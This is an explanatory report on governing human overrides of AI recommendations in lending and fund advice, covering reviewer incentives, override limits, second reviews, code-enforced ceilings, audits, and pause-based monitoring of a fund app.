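| The officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| The officer and borrower come from the same home town | −1.05 |

One officer noted, for example, that a borrower had a pending court case "but he is the plaintiff". Facts like this justify letting people overrule a model, but a weekly target or a shared home town does not. Difficult cases reduced the officers' contribution more than conflicts of interest did. It was 1.39 points lower when a borrower already had loans elsewhere, which makes a case harder to judge.

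These figures are limited because Chen and colleagues had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms, including loans that the AI would have refused, and couldn't see the loans that officers turned down. Lost profit also isn't always harm. The officers charged an average of 14.5% interest where the AI proposed 18.2%, which was good for borrowers.

Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Such encouragement addresses carelessness, but it doesn't remove a conflict of interest, such as an officer's wish to approve a friend's loan.

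### Paying the reviewer

Firms can pay reviewers a salary that doesn't depend on what they approve. This removes the adviser's direct gain from recommending an expensive fund, but loyalty to a friend, pressure from a manager or a sincere belief that expensive funds are better can still influence the decision.

A flat salary also gives reviewers less reason to work hard. Suppose it cuts the adviser's bias from 2.5 to 1, but the adviser stops asking savers about their plans, so the remaining uncertainty rises from 1 to 4. The expected loss falls from 7.25 to 5, which is still worse than the unbiased system's 4. If the uncertainty rises only to 2, the loss is 3, and the adviser's review is better than using the system alone.

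The Chinese lender tried to reward good decisions instead. From July 2024 it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's approvals over the previous 12 months. Afterwards, home-town ties and Friday deadlines no longer had a significant effect on profit. Falling behind colleagues still had one, perhaps because a large screen in the officers' meeting room showed everyone's progress. Complex cases and fatigue did more damage than before, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the greater mental effort the new policy required. Because every officer moved to the new policy at once, its effects are hard to separate from those of anything else that may have changed that summer.

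Paying for quality also requires a measure that matches the client's interests. The British loan examiners described earlier turned away profitable applicants because their bonus was tied to early defaults. For fund advice, a firm could check whether each recommendation suited the saver's circumstances when it was made, instead of waiting years for returns.

### Limiting the size and direction of overrides

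A firm can let reviewers change a recommendation by only a small amount, or only in the direction that earns them less. The table applies these rules to the two advisers from the model. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that the system is unbiased and that each adviser knows everything the system does.

| Rule | Expected loss with a bias of 1 | Expected loss with a bias of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
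| The system decides alone | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| The adviser decides freely | 2.00 | 7.25 |
| The adviser may move the share allocation by at most one step | 2.49 | 3.86 |
| The adviser may only lower the share allocation | 2.85 | 3.63 |

With either limit, even the very biased adviser does slightly better than the system alone. The mildly biased adviser does worse than with full freedom, because the limit blocks some good corrections, but a firm that can't tell its advisers apart may well accept that. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that a single cap for everyone is the best rule when a principal doesn't know how biased its agents are and is sufficiently averse to large errors.

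The last rule should refer to the reviewer's and the firm's gain. Many firms would describe it as allowing overrides "only towards caution", but that phrase can mislead. Refusing a loan is cautious for the lender but may harm the applicant. Holding more cash looks cautious for an investor, but in the Schwab case the firm earned money from that cash. An adviser could be free to move a saver into a cheaper fund but need someone else's approval to move them into one that pays the firm more.

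Advisers can also get around these limits by changing the data entered into the system. Earlier research cited in *Rise of the Machines* found that loan officers have incentives to manipulate applicants' data to get loans approved. An adviser who is not allowed to raise a saver's share allocation could change the saver's answer about risk from "low" to "high" so that the system raises it. The firm needs to log such edits as overrides and have the saver confirm them.

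### Written reasons, later scores and second reviews

Requiring a written reason makes an override slower and leaves a record to check. At the Chinese lender, longer comments went with better decisions, but this doesn't prove that writing improved the decisions, since officers who knew more had more to write. If the firm made long comments compulsory, some officers would pad them.

A reason for an override is more useful if someone later compares it with the outcome, but even the override itself may not be recorded. In the suppliers' experiment, the software didn't save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. A lender that keeps the record can check whether borrowers repaid the loans that its officers approved after the system had refused them, though only months later. It can't check the officers' decisions to overrule an approval, because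 those loans were never made.

The direction of overrides gives an earlier warning. Suppose an adviser overrules the app 40 times and 30 of those changes favour the fund that pays the adviser more. If each change were equally likely to favour either fund, a result at least this lopsided towards the better-paying fund would occur only about once in 900 times. The adviser may have a good reason, such as serving a group of savers whose needs the app handles badly. The firm can check this by comparing the adviser with colleagues who see similar savers but earn nothing from the choice.

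A firm can deter bad overrides by having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of them. If the firm rechecks one in ten overrides and the reviewer spots half of the bad ones, an adviser who makes a bad override has a 5% chance of being caught. If the adviser gains £20 from it, the penalty must exceed £400 to outweigh the gain. Doubling the share of overrides the firm rechecks halves the necessary penalty but doubles the reviewers' work.

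The second reviewer must not share the first one's interests. Chen and colleagues found that officers contributed less when they set an interest rate at or below the one suggested by the colleague who had brought in the customer. This may reflect favours between colleagues. A firm can reduce this risk by assigning second reviews at random, hiding the first reviewer's name and using staff who report to someone outside sales.

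### Limits fixed in code

A written limit depends on people obeying it when they would rather not. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, use the hedge fund Situational Awareness as an example. People chose its investments, which were concentrated in AI infrastructure. The fund reportedly borrowed enough to hold investments worth up to four times its capital. When AI infrastructure shares fell in July 2026, lenders demanded more collateral and the fund had to sell all its listed shares at a discount. Its assets shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion within weeks. For such a fund, Aldridge and Krawciw recommend a schedule for reducing debt at set levels of loss, agreed in advance and reviewed independently of the manager.

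One proposal is for software to enforce limits on automated systems. Each customer-facing agent would have a ceiling on any single action and another on its total over a period. Any action above the single-action ceiling would go to a person. People outside the team that built the agent would set and review both ceilings. The system's objective would need the same review, approval and version control as any other risk policy, so that nobody could change it unnoticed.

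An action ceiling can fail to cover an app that only makes recommendations, because the saver takes the action. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The chatbot took no action, but a Canadian tribunal still held the airline responsible. Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that a ceiling should also count what customers can reasonably be expected to do in response to an agent's statements.

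Code will also enforce a bad limit as reliably as a good one. Suppose the fund app may not recommend a fund whose yearly fee is more than 0.3 percentage points above that of the cheapest suitable one. If the index fund charges 0.2%, this limit blocks the managed fund charging 1.5% but permits the slightly more expensive fund at 0.3%, which costs each saver about £480 over 20 years. Software that detects changes in the app's behaviour wouldn't help, because the app would be working as approved.

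Someone must be able to change a limit, and that person may also have a conflict of interest. Aldridge and Krawciw have firms report to the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee but don't prescribe a voting rule. A firm could let any duty manager tighten a limit immediately and require a committee vote to loosen it, with sales executives excluded from the vote. This would stop one person from raising the fee limit at the end of a bad quarter. But it would also delay useful changes, and it would fail if every committee member's bonus depended on the firm's revenue.

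### Auditing the system's objective

Limiting human overrides protects clients only if the system makes better decisions than the people who would override it. In the model, a system that adds two steps to everyone's share allocation has an expected loss of 8. If an audit leads the firm to cut that bias to half a step, the loss falls to 4.25. Letting the adviser with a bias of 2.5 decide would slightly reduce the expected loss before this correction but considerably increase it afterwards. The firm should therefore reconsider its override rules whenever an audit changes the system.

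The auditor needs to examine the objective and the other places, described earlier, where the firm's interests can enter the system. This requires running test cases as well as reading the settings and change history. An audit covers the system as it was on the day of the test, so a new version needs another audit.

Independence is hard to secure because the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. A fixed term helps because it prevents the firm from dismissing an auditor for an unwelcome finding. A duty to report serious findings to the regulator also helps. Both measures make audits more expensive. A small adviser that buys its app from a supplier may not be able to afford its own audit, but several such firms could share the cost of one.

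### The fund app with a person in the loop

If a firm has an adviser approve every recommendation before the saver sees it, the adviser can move savers into funds that pay higher commissions. The savings-bank experiment suggests that savers would be more likely to follow recommendations an adviser has approved. But the bankers in that experiment were paid for accuracy, so it doesn't show how bankers on commission would have used that trust.

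An adviser can also tilt the results in the firm's favour while making only correct overrides. Suppose the app puts 50 savers too heavily into shares, which earns the firm more, and 50 too lightly. The adviser corrects 40 of the overly cautious recommendations and none of the overly risky ones. Total errors fall from 100 to 60, and every override is scored as correct, but 50 of the remaining 60 errors favour the firm.

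Scoring the overrides can't reveal this, so the second reviewers also have to sample recommendations that the adviser left unchanged. If they check 48 of those 960 a day, they will find about three errors, too few to judge whether the errors favour the firm. Over 20 working days they will find about 60, enough to show clearly that most do.

### The fund app with a person on the loop

A monitor who can only pause the app has less opportunity to favour particular funds, but the conflict of interest still affects when they act. Suppose a faulty update moves an extra 200 savers a day from the index fund to the expensive managed fund, each investing £10,000. With the figures used earlier, each day's delay earns the firm another £18,000 a year and will cost those savers about £1.1 million over 20 years. A monitor whose bonus depends on revenue has a reason to wait for more evidence before pausing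 the app, but would probably react quickly to a fault that sent everyone to the index fund.

The firm can reduce this temptation by setting the alert thresholds in advance and having the app pause automatically when the share of savers sent to the managed fund jumps. The monitor should report to the risk department and should not be able to cancel the pause alone. The firm also has to check what savers see while the app is paused. If the fallback is a page of "featured funds" chosen by the sales team, even a justified pause could send savers to the wrong fund.

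None of this catches a bias that was there from the start. If the app has always favoured the slightly more expensive fund, its daily figures look normal and no alert goes off.

### The fund app with people in command

The people in command decide what the app aims for, which funds it can show and how the firm pays its reviewers. They can restore the conflict of interest without changing any individual recommendation. For example, they might remove the cheapest fund from the list, cut the budget for second reviews or give monitors a bonus based on sales. Any of these choices would affect every saver, and could be made for a respectable business reason.

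Limits in code don't bind people who can rewrite the code, so these decisions need a check from outside the sales business. The firm could publish the app's objective and its rules for choosing funds, and require independent directors to approve any change that raises the firm's income per saver. The auditor could then compare the published rules with the running system. But if the directors see only a summary written by the executives who want the change, those executives have the real authority, which is the problem Aghion and Tirole describe.

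Charging the same fee for every fund, as described earlier, would remove most of the incentive to distort the app's choice between them. The firm could then safely give its advisers more freedom to correct that choice. Advice to withdraw money would still need protection from anyone whose pay depends on keeping savers invested.
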